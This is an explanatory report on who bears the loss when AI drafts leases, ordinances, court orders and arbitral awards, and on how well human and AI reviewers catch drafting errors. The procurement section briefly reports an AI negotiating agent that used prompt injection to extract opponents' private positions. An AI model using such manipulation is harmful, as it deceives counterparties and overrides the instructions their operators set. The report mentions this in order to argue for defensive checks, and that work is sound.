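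The first two claims would not help Nora, because nobody meant to harm her. The third could matter to her, because Illinois courts define the practice of law to include "the preparation of legal instruments of all kinds". If a court ruled that OpenAI practises law when ChatGPT writes a motion, the same reasoning would probably apply to leases and wills.

Nippon Life may not be the right party to win that ruling. Kalish notes that it sued under a nineteenth-century law aimed at unlicensed individuals rather than the 1917 Illinois law banning corporations from providing legal services, which looks like the better fit. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court described the older law as protecting people from the mistakes of unqualified representatives, but Nippon Life was the opponent of the person who received the advice.

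In 2014 South Carolina's Supreme Court found that LegalZoom was not practising law when it helped customers fill in forms. Other courts may see a chatbot differently because it generates new text, while LegalZoom's customers were completing text that people had already written.

Proving unauthorised practice could raise the standard that the tool maker has to meet, though it would not by itself repay a user's loss. In *Bowers v. Transamerica Title Insurance* (1983), an escrow company's non-lawyer employee prepared the papers for a property sale and left the debt owed to the sellers unsecured. The Washington Supreme Court held the company to the standard of a lawyer. On that approach, Nora could ask whether a competent lawyer would have put a 30-day notice clause in a two-year lease without mentioning it.

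Nora's situation is closer to that of the bridal business owner who sued OpenAI over confidentiality agreements she drafted with ChatGPT. If OpenAI's standard terms apply to the owner, OpenAI can try to move her case to arbitration, which it could not easily do with Nippon Life's.

### Bills that would change the answer

When Nippon Life sued, New York legislators were advancing a bill that would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue, according to Legal.io's *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. That right would help Nora only if the ban covers what a chatbot does as well as what it calls itself. Otherwise a maker could comply by labeling the chatbot more clearly, much as the seller of Quicken Family Lawyer could in Texas in 1999.

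The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers and count financial injury as harm. Most claims over bad clauses fail because the injury is only financial, and the bill would remove that obstacle. Congress has not passed it.

### Makers or users?

The best argument for making toolmakers bear the loss is that they can prevent mistakes far more cheaply than users can. Suppose a tool writes 100,000 leases a year, and 1% contain a legal defect that costs the user $6,000 each.

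| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Every user pays a lawyer $300 to check the lease, and the lawyers catch everything | $30,000,000 | $0 | $30,000,000 |
| The maker spends $1,000,000 on testing, which halves the defects | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

Testing by the maker is the best option, but the maker has little financial reason to pay for it if users bear the losses. The two lawyers in Bloomberg Government also argue that it is unfair for AI companies to "free ride" on the trust that lawyers have earned by being subject to malpractice suits, sanctions and disbarment.

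One reply is that a language model is harder to fix than a template, because retraining only makes an error less likely and might make another more likely. A maker might also refuse to draft leases if it were liable for losses of $6,000,000, which come to $60 a lease, three times the price of a month's subscription. People who can't afford $300 for a lawyer would then go back to copying old forms.

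One argument for putting the loss on users is that they know what they want a document to do, while a company with millions of users can't know what each of them has in mind. Nora knew she wanted a tenant for two years, the notice clause was in plain English, and nobody made her sign. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government, thinks people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their lawyer.

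The argument that users should check the output is strong for names, dates and rent, but much weaker for law. If a state bans a certain late fee, a landlord who doesn't know about the ban can read the lease carefully and still not notice the illegal fee. Telling users to check such a clause doesn't help, because they turned to the tool for the knowledge they would need to check it.

Morgan Lewis proposes dividing responsibility between vendors and customers according to how clear the instructions were. That would suit drafting tools too, as long as makers also answered for legally defective clauses. Nora asked for two years, so the maker would be responsible for the notice clause. The difficult cases are omissions that a good lawyer would have asked about. A tool can ask too, so a maker whose tool never does has less excuse to blame a vague prompt.

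Makers can set this boundary themselves without waiting for a court or legislature. In the example, testing costs $10 a lease and the remaining defects cost $30, so a maker could sell a lease with a guarantee against legal defects for a little over $40.

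## Who answers when AI drafts ordinances, court orders and arbitral awards?

Nora could have refused to sign her lease, but nobody can opt out of an ordinance or a court order. An arbitral award is the decision of a private judge whom both sides agreed in advance to use, but they had no say over its text.

| Text | Who puts it into force | Whom it binds | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinance | The council, by a vote | Everyone in the city | Repeal, or a court ruling that it is invalid |
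| Court order | The judge | The parties to the case | Correction by the judge, or appeal |
| Arbitral award | The arbitrator | The parties who agreed to arbitrate | Annulment by a court, on narrow grounds |

People harmed by an ordinance, court order or arbitral award can rarely sue its drafter for malpractice, because the drafter was not working for them. In the US, councillors, judges and arbitrators are also largely immune from claims for damages, so that they can decide without fear of a lawsuit. Usually the only remedy is to have the text overturned.

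### The Kingsland ordinance

In late 2025 Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, heard talk of a data centre coming to the city, which has about 20,000 residents and had no rules for one. He found rules proposed in DeKalb County, which includes part of Atlanta, and on 23 December he gave them to ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute.

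In Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the journalist Steven Hsieh reconstructed the episode from Spell's chat history. ChatGPT wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise. Before the vote, one council member praised the text but admitted not knowing who had put it together. The council passed it 3–0 on 9 March 2026, with one member absent.

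The ordinance allowed data centres of more than 100,000 square feet only in light and heavy industrial zones, but Kingsland has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026), which summarises Hsieh's findings. The reference to heavy industrial zones probably came from DeKalb, whose zoning code includes such a district. The mistake did little harm, because the one developer who came forward asked for light industrial zoning.

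Another clause let the city manager waive the requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water. The clause may be valid, but whether it was misaligned depends on whether it is judged by the wishes of the manager who typed the prompt, the council that voted, or the residents who share the water supply.

The most serious failure was procedural and outside ChatGPT's control. Georgia law requires a public hearing before a zoning decision, and Kingsland held none, though Spell maintains that the city may not have needed one. Eleven days after the vote, the businessman Kirk Tovey asked the city to rezone land for a nearly 700-acre industrial park that could include data centres. Spell learned about the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of the conservation group St. Marys Riverkeeper. Later that day he asked ChatGPT to reword an email to her "without sound like we broke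 the law".

Tovey withdrew his request after the commander of a nearby submarine base objected. According to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), Spell apologised in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight", and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. The council later rescinded the ordinance, as Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*.

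A separate ordinance, on stopping contaminated water from flowing back into the public supply, also contained errors. ChatGPT offered to expand a draft into a full ordinance, add a list of fees and write a guide for staff, and Spell accepted every offer. Two weeks later the city adopted the package almost unchanged. According to Raw Story, the water superintendent said customers should have paid the $25 registration fee once, not every year. Downing adds that the superintendent did not recognise another of the fees.

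Both errors were easy to catch. Someone with Kingsland's zoning code could have found the missing district, and the superintendent could identify the wrong fee when a reporter asked. A city employee adapting DeKalb's rules by hand might have copied the same phrase, since local governments have long borrowed each other's laws, but would have had to work through the text line by line. The hearing would also have put the draft in front of people with a reason to read it closely, much as a contract goes to the other side's lawyer.

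The city manager answers to the council, and the council answers to voters. Neither is likely to owe anyone damages. Georgia law exempts cities from liability for errors in using their legislative powers. In *Bogan v. Scott-Harris* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that local legislators are immune from federal civil rights claims for damages over their legislative acts. If Tovey had spent money on plans that relied on the ordinance, he probably could not have recovered it from anyone.

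Voters can judge a lawmaker's use of AI only if they know about it. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the councillor Ramiro Rosário used ChatGPT in 2023 to write an ordinance that stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He told his colleagues only after they had passed it. Transformer describes the ordinance as one of the first known to be AI-generated.

Hsieh sent more than 150 public records requests to over 120 local governments, asking for chatbot sessions used in writing laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege, and a handful sent screenshots. Spell, Kingsland's manager, handed over all 1,974 of his sessions. Kingsland is the best-documented case partly because he was unusually forthcoming, and it may not be worse than other cities.

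### Orders that lawyers write for judges

Judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare their orders, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). A lawyer's unchecked draft can therefore become a court's ruling.

This apparently happened to Nimat Shahid, whose husband, Sufyan Esaam, obtained a divorce in Georgia in July 2022. He had notified her by publication, a substitute for delivering the papers in person. She asked the court to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas and that he had not tried hard enough to find her. A DeKalb County judge refused in an order signed in May 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), and the order relied on two cases that do not exist.

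In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals wrote that the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order. She had already cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, so both the judge and Shahid's side could have looked them up before the judge signed it. Shahid pointed out the problem on appeal. Lynch ignored it in her reply and cited 15 cases, 11 of them invented or irrelevant.

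In June 2025, 13 months after the faulty order, the appeal court cancelled it, told the trial court to hold a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed. The appeal court suspected AI but made no finding about who or what had put the cases into the order. Shahid, as the opposing party, could not normally have sued Lynch for malpractice.

The invented cases helped Shahid get the order overturned. The appeal court had no transcript of the original hearing, and without one it normally presumes that the trial judge was right. The two fake cases were enough to overcome that presumption. An order that cited real cases but misdescribed the evidence would have been much harder to overturn.

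Less than three months after that ruling, another Georgia judge signed an order full of bad citations. It denied a new trial to Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes. According to the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Payne v. The State* (2026), the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had prepared most of the order. When the justices asked her about its citations in March 2026, she said she did not believe they were in the version she had submitted. Nine days later she acknowledged that she had used AI to draft it and had not checked the cases.

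The court cancelled the order, suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and barred both sides' lawyers from drafting the replacement. It urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully, since lawyers may have used AI to write them. It did not punish the trial judge but left room for other bodies to act, including the commission that handles complaints about Georgia judges. Payne still had to wait for a decision on her appeal.

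### Orders drafted in judges' chambers

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had drafted with AI. Henry Wingate's order in a Mississippi civil rights case named parties who were not in the case, misquoted a statute and referred to declarations by four people unconnected to the case, according to MeriTalk. Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey investor lawsuit attributed invented quotations to the defendants.

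The lawyers in the cases caught the errors. In New Jersey, the defence wrote to Neals on 22 July and he withdrew the opinion the next day. Wingate at first declined to explain what had gone wrong. Both judges explained the errors only after Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them.

Wingate said a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant", as Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight* (2025) reports. Neals blamed a law student intern who had used ChatGPT. Both judges said the orders had skipped their chambers' usual review, which they had since tightened, according to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025).

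In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley argues that judges cannot shift the blame to their staff any more than lawyers can. That seems right, since an order has force only because a judge issues it. But the consequences differ greatly. Lynch was fined and Leslie was suspended, while neither federal judge appears to have been formally punished.

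Court systems have since adopted more rules for their own use of AI, though some were already in development. Interim guidance from a federal task force formed earlier in 2025 went to courts on 31 July, about a week after Neals withdrew his opinion. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, it allows judges and staff to experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases. *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025) announced the New York court system's own policy in October.

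Morgan Lewis' *California Courts Adopt Rule Governing the State's Generative AI Use* (2025) describes a rule requiring the state's courts to adopt policies if they allow generative AI. The binding rule applies to court staff, but it applies to judges only for work other than deciding cases. A separate advisory standard addresses judges' use of AI in their decisions.

These policies probably would not have prevented most of the errors. The two federal orders went out because nobody completed the ordinary review, which would have been a failure no matter who drafted them. The policies also apply only to people who work for the courts, so they do not cover proposed orders drafted by lawyers. For those orders, the only guidance Georgia's trial judges have is their supreme court's advice to read them carefully.

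### Awards that nobody can appeal

Michael Saydah, an arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), heard John LaPaglia's antitrust and warranty claims against Valve, which runs the video game store Steam. He rejected them all in a 29-page award, issued over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs. In April 2025 LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to annul the award, arguing that Saydah had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI, as SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports.

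The petition alleged that Saydah had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before a trip, and that the award contained claims about the games market that neither side had put in evidence. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written one paragraph, and its answer pointed to AI. That is weak evidence, because chatbots cannot reliably recognise AI writing. The unsupported claims are a better sign that something went wrong, though Saydah could have added them from general knowledge.

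The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, so it never decided whether AI had written the award or whether that would matter. LaPaglia's original claims involved federal antitrust law, but under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Badgerow v. Walters* (2022), a federal court asked to annul an award cannot base its jurisdiction on the issues in the underlying dispute. The sum at stake was also below the $75,000 needed to bring the case to federal court on other grounds. Most consumer claims are small, so other consumers who suspect an AI-written award will often have to go to a state court.

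Even a court with jurisdiction could not have annulled the award merely for being wrong. The Federal Arbitration Act limits annulment to serious faults such as corruption, bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding his powers, which is why LaPaglia framed his complaint as one about delegation. AAA rules let arbitrators correct clerical and arithmetical slips but not reconsider the merits, so neither annulment nor correction covers an invented fact. The rules also shield the arbitrator and the association from liability. Only Saydah could have caught an error before the award took effect.

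The AAA has since introduced an openly AI-based alternative. Its AI arbitrator launched in November 2025, initially for construction disputes in which the parties agree to a decision based only on documents. The system summarises each side's case and lets the parties correct the summary. It then analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs.

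Because both sides consent, a loser would struggle to argue that the arbitrator secretly handed the decision to a machine. The parties can also correct a misunderstanding of their case before it affects the result. But they do not approve the reasoning in the draft award, so catching an invented fact depends on the human arbitrator. Like a lawyer checking an AI-drafted contract, the arbitrator has to find the error in a text that already looks finished. If the arbitrator misses it, the loser faces the same narrow grounds for annulment that LaPaglia did.

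## Do lawyers catch the errors when they review AI drafts?

Bar associations, courts and the AAA's AI arbitration service all rely on a person reading the draft before it takes effect. No published experiment appears to have given lawyers AI-drafted contracts with known errors and counted how many they found. The closest studies used law students, court files or AI reviewers. Reviewers in these studies often caught most of the errors but still missed enough to matter.

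### Trials with law students

In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran what they describe as the first randomised controlled trial of AI help with legal analysis (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Fifty-nine students each did four tasks, two with GPT-4 and two without, and the professors graded the work without knowing who had used AI. On one task, drafting a contract of up to two pages between a homeowner and a house painter, students averaged 3.24 out of 4 with GPT-4 and 3.00 without, and took 48 minutes instead of 70. It was the only task with a statistically significant gain in quality.

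*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial of newer tools, first reported in 2025. Each of 127 students did six tasks: two with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering; two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources first; and two without AI. According to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), o1-preview improved quality by 10% to 28% on four of the tasks, and Vincent by 8% to 15%. Both tools saved time on five of the tasks.

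*New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) confirms that the gains in quality did not extend to contract drafting. But the trial included only one contract, a confidentiality agreement, and the 2023 trial, which used an older model, found its clearest gain on a painter's contract. That contract may have suited AI better because the students received the main terms and only had to write them up. The two contracts were short and gave opposite results, so it is unclear whether AI makes contracts better.

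Neither trial counted the errors that students caught, so they could have caught half of them or nearly all. The closest measure is the number of hallucinations left in the finished work. The 2025 researchers found 11 in work done with o1-preview and 3 in work done with Vincent, which was about the same as without AI. Students used each tool for about 254 pieces of work, so roughly one in 23 of the o1-preview pieces contained a hallucination if no piece had more than one.

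In a third trial, about 100 Minnesota students wrote a memo without AI and then had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker memos often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. Some students accepted harmful changes even though they knew their subject better than a lawyer who opens an unfamiliar AI draft.

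Part of that decline may be chance, because a student who does unusually well once tends to score lower the next time. Everyone revised with AI, so there was no comparison group that revised for 20 minutes without it. Daniel Schwarcz worked on all three trials, so they are not fully independent.

### Checking court files

The best evidence on whether reviewers catch AI mistakes comes from debt collection. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff check whether the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues trained 66 law students to do this check on real files from Los Angeles. Each student reviewed 12 files, with up to ten minutes per file, and judged seven requirements in each, such as whether the creditor had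 sued in time. A randomly chosen group also saw an AI assistant's verdict on each requirement, with supporting quotations from the file.

The assistant raised accuracy on the average requirement by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time by 26%. The students' success at spotting defective files varied with the type of defect:

| Defect | Reviews of files with this defect | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
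|---|---|---|---|
| Should have blocked the judgment | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Should have reduced the sum | 18 | 11 | 17 |
| Creditor could have fixed it by amending its papers | 44 | 38 | 39 |

Even with the assistant, students missed two of the 11 most serious defects. With so few defects, the difference between catching nine and catching eight could be chance, but the improvement in the second row is less likely to be.

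The students usually noticed when the assistant was wrong, but they accepted some wrong verdicts on requirements that students without the assistant had judged correctly. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. On one requirement, the assistant alone was right 93% of the time and students using it were right 91% of the time, so their review made the results slightly worse.

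The court's staff have less time than the students did. They spend about four minutes on each file, and the files average about 55 pages. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment and found six with defects that should have blocked the judgment. The court had not rejected any of the six on those grounds. The students also had a standard checklist, which the staff lacked, and it may have helped them as much as the extra time did.

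Contracts are probably harder to review than these files. Each requirement was a specific question that could be answered from the file, whereas a contract reviewer also has to judge whether the text serves the client. The assistant could quote the file to support each verdict, but a tool that drafts a new clause has no similar source to quote unless it has the client's playbook or instructions.

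Lawyers also make mistakes when they check documents that people wrote. ABA Journal's *AI software is more accurate, faster than attorneys when assessing NDAs* describes an older test by the software company LawGeex, in which lawyers looked for problems in five real confidentiality agreements. The lawyers averaged 85% accuracy and took 92 minutes, while the company's software scored 94% in 26 seconds. LawGeex had an interest in its software beating the lawyers, but less reason to care about the lawyers' exact score. Experienced lawyers got no more than 72% right in *Better Bill GPT* (2025), which tested them on the duller job of deciding whether to approve legal bills.

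### Why reviewers stop checking

People are more likely to leave a machine's mistake alone if fixing it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. In contract drafting, accepting a clause takes little effort, but changing one can mean rewriting it, checking the definitions again and explaining the change to the other side.

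Better tools may make reviewers less careful. Choi and colleagues cite research on recruiters by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI improves. Suppose a tool gets 25 of every 100 clauses wrong and a wary lawyer catches 80% of the errors, leaving 5. The tool then improves to 5 errors per 100 clauses, but the lawyer, who now rarely finds anything, catches only 30% of them, leaving 3.5. The tool makes 80% fewer errors, but only 30% fewer reach the client.

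Fluent writing gives reviewers little reason to be suspicious. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai test, people rated drafts for clarity, helpfulness and appropriate length, and the top AI tool averaged 8.13 out of 9 while the lawyers averaged 7.53, according to LawNext. A reviewer who takes clear prose as a sign of careful thought will also trust clearly written drafts that contain errors.

AI reviewers can stop checking too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI-drafted financial briefs and could look up any figure in the company's accounts. In almost every review it looked up either everything or nothing, and it switched near the point where checking stopped being worthwhile. It fixed the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up the line that exposed the error, so it missed errors only when it didn't look up that line. This isn't direct evidence about people,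 but it suggests that when a source can settle the matter, the main difficulty is getting the reviewer to consult it.

People who come across invented citations may become more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across invented citations said they checked AI output more often. But the cause could run the other way, because students who check more will find more invented citations. The survey also relied on students' own accounts of their habits.

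Telling lawyers to check AI drafts is not enough to keep errors out of filings. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), by James Bryan Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, cites the Mississippi case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026). A law firm in that case had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations.

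### Missing text is harder to find than wrong text

A reviewer can look up a cited case or clause and find that it doesn't exist, but when a carve-out is missing, nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to think of it.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. The experiment did not count false alarms, and it used psychology papers rather than contracts, but lawyers reading a contract face the same difficulty of noticing what is missing.

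Some wrong statements are also hard to catch. For *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted false citations in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and tested AI systems that look for them. According to Williams, the systems reliably spotted cases that did not exist but struggled when a real case did not support the claim. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct, so a lawyer using it would have had to clear those false alarms by hand. A misaligned clause, such as a promise of "reasonable efforts" where the client wanted a firm duty, is similarly hard to spot.

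Williams goes further and argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, so reviewing the output cannot be enough even in principle. That is too strong for contracts. With a written note of the customer's instructions, a reviewer could have found the missing carve-out in version B of the software contract in a minute. But Williams is right about points that nobody raised. A note of Maria's instructions would not have led a reviewer to ask who inherits if her husband dies first. To think of that question, the reviewer has to consider what could happen to her family, which is much of the work of drafting a will.

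### Can checking cost more than AI saves?

Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that AI is often worth little to lawyers after counting the time they spend checking it. Models have no contact with the facts, and lawyers cannot see how they reach an answer. Because lawyers must be honest and must not mislead a court, each gain in speed brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output. The paper starts from cases in which courts reprimanded lawyers for false material.

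Practitioners have made two main replies. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence, and that lawyers use AI for parts of a file, so its weakness at one task does not make it useless for the rest. Leigh Vickery of Level Legal, whose article is introduced in eDiscovery Today's *Verification-Value Paradox* (2026), accepts more of the argument, writing in Law Journal Newsletters (2026) that checking is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Drafting a contract that a client will sign is core legal work, so Vickery's reply supports Yuvaraj's argument for the documents that matter most here.

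The trials do not refute Yuvaraj, because the recorded times leave out the supervisor's review. Students who used GPT-4 finished the painter's contract 22 minutes sooner, including whatever checking they did, but they were told to stop when they would feel comfortable giving the work to a supervising attorney. If the supervisor needed 22 more minutes to review an AI-assisted contract than one the student wrote alone, the saving would disappear.

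A simple calculation shows how much checking a lawyer can afford. Suppose a lawyer takes 12 minutes to draft a clause and an AI tool drafts one instantly. The lawyer checks every AI draft and rewrites the faulty ones from scratch. In the LegalBenchmarks.ai test, 26.7% of the best tool's drafts were unreliable, so rewriting takes 0.267 × 12 = 3.2 minutes per clause on average. AI saves time only if

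checking time + 3.2 minutes < 12 minutes,

which means that checking has to take less than 8.8 minutes per clause.

That is plenty of time to check a routine clause. A 150-word clause takes well under a minute to read, which leaves about eight minutes to compare it with the client's instructions and the rest of the contract. Yuvaraj's argument is more convincing when the lawyer has to research whether a clause is lawful, or already has a good clause on file. If adapting the existing clause takes three minutes, the same calculation leaves only 2.2 minutes to check the AI version.

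The calculation also assumes that review catches every fault and that the lawyer's rewrite is sound. Lawyers' own first drafts failed more often than the best tool's in the same test, so the rewrite may need checking too. However, the 12 minutes include no time for checking a clause the lawyer wrote alone, and counting that time would make AI look better.

Dropping the assumption of perfect review shows how a careless reviewer can appear more productive. The checking times and catch rates in this table are invented:

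| Review of each AI clause | Checking | Average rewriting | Total | Faulty clauses left per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough, catches every fault | 8 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 11.2 minutes | 0 |
| Quick, catches half | 4 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 5.6 minutes | 13 |
| None | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 minutes | 27 |

The quick reviewer saves more than half of the usual 12 minutes, while the thorough one saves less than a minute. A firm that measured only speed would reward the quick reviewer, even though that reviewer would leave 13 clauses in 100 faulty.

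Over 100 clauses, thorough review takes 560 minutes longer and catches about 13 more faults, or roughly 42 minutes per additional fault. At $400 an hour, finding and fixing each one costs about $280. That is expensive for a clumsy sentence but very little compared with a missing carve-out that costs $2,800,000, and the lawyer can't know which kind of fault a clause contains before checking it.

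## Which oversight practices have proven workable?

Checking an AI-drafted clause thoroughly can take almost as long as writing it by hand. An oversight practice therefore helps most if it leaves people less to check or directs them to the clauses where mistakes could cost the most. Law firms and companies already use several such practices, but nobody appears to have measured how many faulty clauses any of them keeps out of signed contracts. The available evidence comes from related tasks and from companies' descriptions of their own systems.

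### Locked templates

With a locked template, lawyers write every clause in advance, as they did for document assembly. The model only turns the user's request into choices and filled blanks. A customer might type that it wants a five-year software contract at $200,000 a year, with liability capped at the total fees and no limit for data breaches. The model would return something like this:

| Field | Model's answer | Answers the template allows |
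|---|---|---|
| Length | 5 years | 1 to 10 years |
| Yearly fee | $200,000 | Any amount |
| Liability cap | Total fees | 12 months' fees, total fees, or no cap |
| Data breaches | Uncapped | Uncapped, or under the general cap |

The model supplies four answers, and ordinary software uses them to assemble the contract. Because the model doesn't write or edit the wording, it cannot invent a clause or change one unnoticed, and the reviewer can check those answers instead of 60 pages.

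The template also makes it harder to forget data breaches, because that field must be filled. But a model that must fill every field may guess. In version B of the software contract, where the lawyer asked only for "a cap on the supplier's liability", it might well have put data breaches under the general cap. A better design would make the model quote the user's words in support of each answer, and leave the field blank for a person to fill if the user said nothing that supports one.

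Locked templates do not catch errors in the template itself, such as the missing fallback in Maria's will. Sönke Lund, who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, sees the same weakness in LawFairy, an English immigration law firm whose software applies encoded rules. He warns that such a system may not recognise that a client's facts call for an exception nobody encoded (Thomas, 2026, *Future of law*).

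Decades of document assembly show that the method is practical, though the 2011 wills study found that its documents can still be faulty. There is less evidence on adding a language model. Philip Young co-founded Garfield.Law, an English law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. He told Thomas that hallucinations fall dramatically because a rule-based system has overall control of the language model, but he gave no figures.

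### Clause menus with limits

A fixed template cannot handle a supplier who wants different terms. A clause menu lets the tool negotiate, but only among terms the company has already approved.

Walmart has used this approach since 2021, with a chatbot made by the California company Pactum. The chatbot negotiates small contracts for equipment Walmart uses, such as shopping carts, but not for the goods it sells. Walmart gives it a budget and priorities, and the chatbot bargains with the suppliers' human staff. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reports that the chatbot has negotiated with 2,000 suppliers at once, finishing in days what used to take weeks. According to the business website Leaders, it reached deals with 68% of suppliers and saved Walmart about 3%. Both accounts draw on the same Bloomberg report, so they count as one source.

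The 68% is not a success rate for drafting, because a tool with firm limits should fail to agree with some suppliers rather than accept terms its owner has ruled out. Pactum says in *Capture savings* that its customers set the limits before launch, that anything outside them goes to the customer's staff, and that the system records every offer. Most companies lack the staff to negotiate with most of their suppliers, according to a Procurement Magazine (2026) article favourable to Pactum. Some of the 3% saving may therefore come from negotiating where nobody did before.

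Three in four suppliers told Walmart that they preferred negotiating with the chatbot to negotiating with a person, according to Gizmodo, and Procurement Magazine puts the figure at 80%. But a supplier who prefers the chatbot can still sign a faulty clause, and no count of faulty clauses in these contracts appears to be public.

In the software contract, the customer could have set a minimum cap of $1,000,000 and required the carve-out. The tool would then have sent a cap of 12 months' fees to a person. But the limits have to cover combinations of clauses. Suppose the customer allows two fallbacks, a cap at 12 months' fees and a general cap that includes data breaches. A tool that checks each clause separately could accept both, and together they produce the full $2,800,000 gap.

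The other side may also try to manipulate the tool. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a competition, led by MIT researchers, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. One of the strongest agents used prompt injection, meaning text written to override another model's instructions, to make opponents reveal their private negotiating positions. An opponent could use the same method against limits that a company writes only into its model's prompt. Using ordinary software to check the final terms against those limits before anyone is bound is safer. Such checks matter more as AI negotiation spreads. PYMNTS reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now run AI negotiators at scale and on binding terms, while the rules for governing them lag behind.

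### Comparing the final text with the approved text

Before signing, someone uses comparison software to list every difference between the signature copy and the last text both sides approved, then accounts for each one. This kind of software predates language models and gives the same result every time. The comparison has to use the two files themselves, because a drafting tool's own list of changes will leave out any silent edits.

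Suppose that in version A the two companies had approved actual wording by email:

- Approved text: "The supplier's total liability shall not exceed $1,000,000. This limit does not apply to data breaches."
- Copy for signature: "The supplier's total liability shall not exceed the fees paid in the previous 12 months."

The software would report one replacement:

| Deleted | Inserted |
|---|---|
| "$1,000,000. This limit does not apply to data breaches" | "the fees paid in the previous 12 months" |

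Anyone who read that line would have seen that the carve-out was missing, and the check takes seconds. In version B, comparing drafts would have found nothing, because the carve-out was never in any draft and comparison can only catch the loss of text that somebody has already written.

If someone changes the definition of "Fees" on page 2 of a contract, a comparison of the two drafts shows the new definition but not its effect on the cap on page 40. And if the AI tool rewords the whole contract, hundreds of harmless differences can hide the one that matters. Having the tool return only the clause it was asked to change solves this second problem, because any other difference in the comparison is then a mistake.

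Two similar checks, neither requiring legal judgement, would have helped in real cases. Ian Gottlieb, the Connecticut lawyer who said ChatGPT had altered his brief, could have compared the brief with the version he pasted in. Mayer Brown could have matched its three filing numbers against the public notices for the 2001 General Motors loan, and would have found that one did not belong to that loan.

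Comparison software works by exact matching, so there is no doubt about what it detects, but no one has measured how often people run it and read the result.

### Spending review time where the harm is

Reviewers can also divide their time according to how much damage a fault in each clause could do. In an invented example, a lawyer has two hours to review a 30-clause contract, and each clause has a 5% chance of being faulty. A fault in one of the six most important clauses, such as the liability cap, costs $100,000, and a fault in any other clause costs $1,000. The lawyer's chance of catching a fault rises steadily with the time spent on a clause, reaching 100% at eight minutes.

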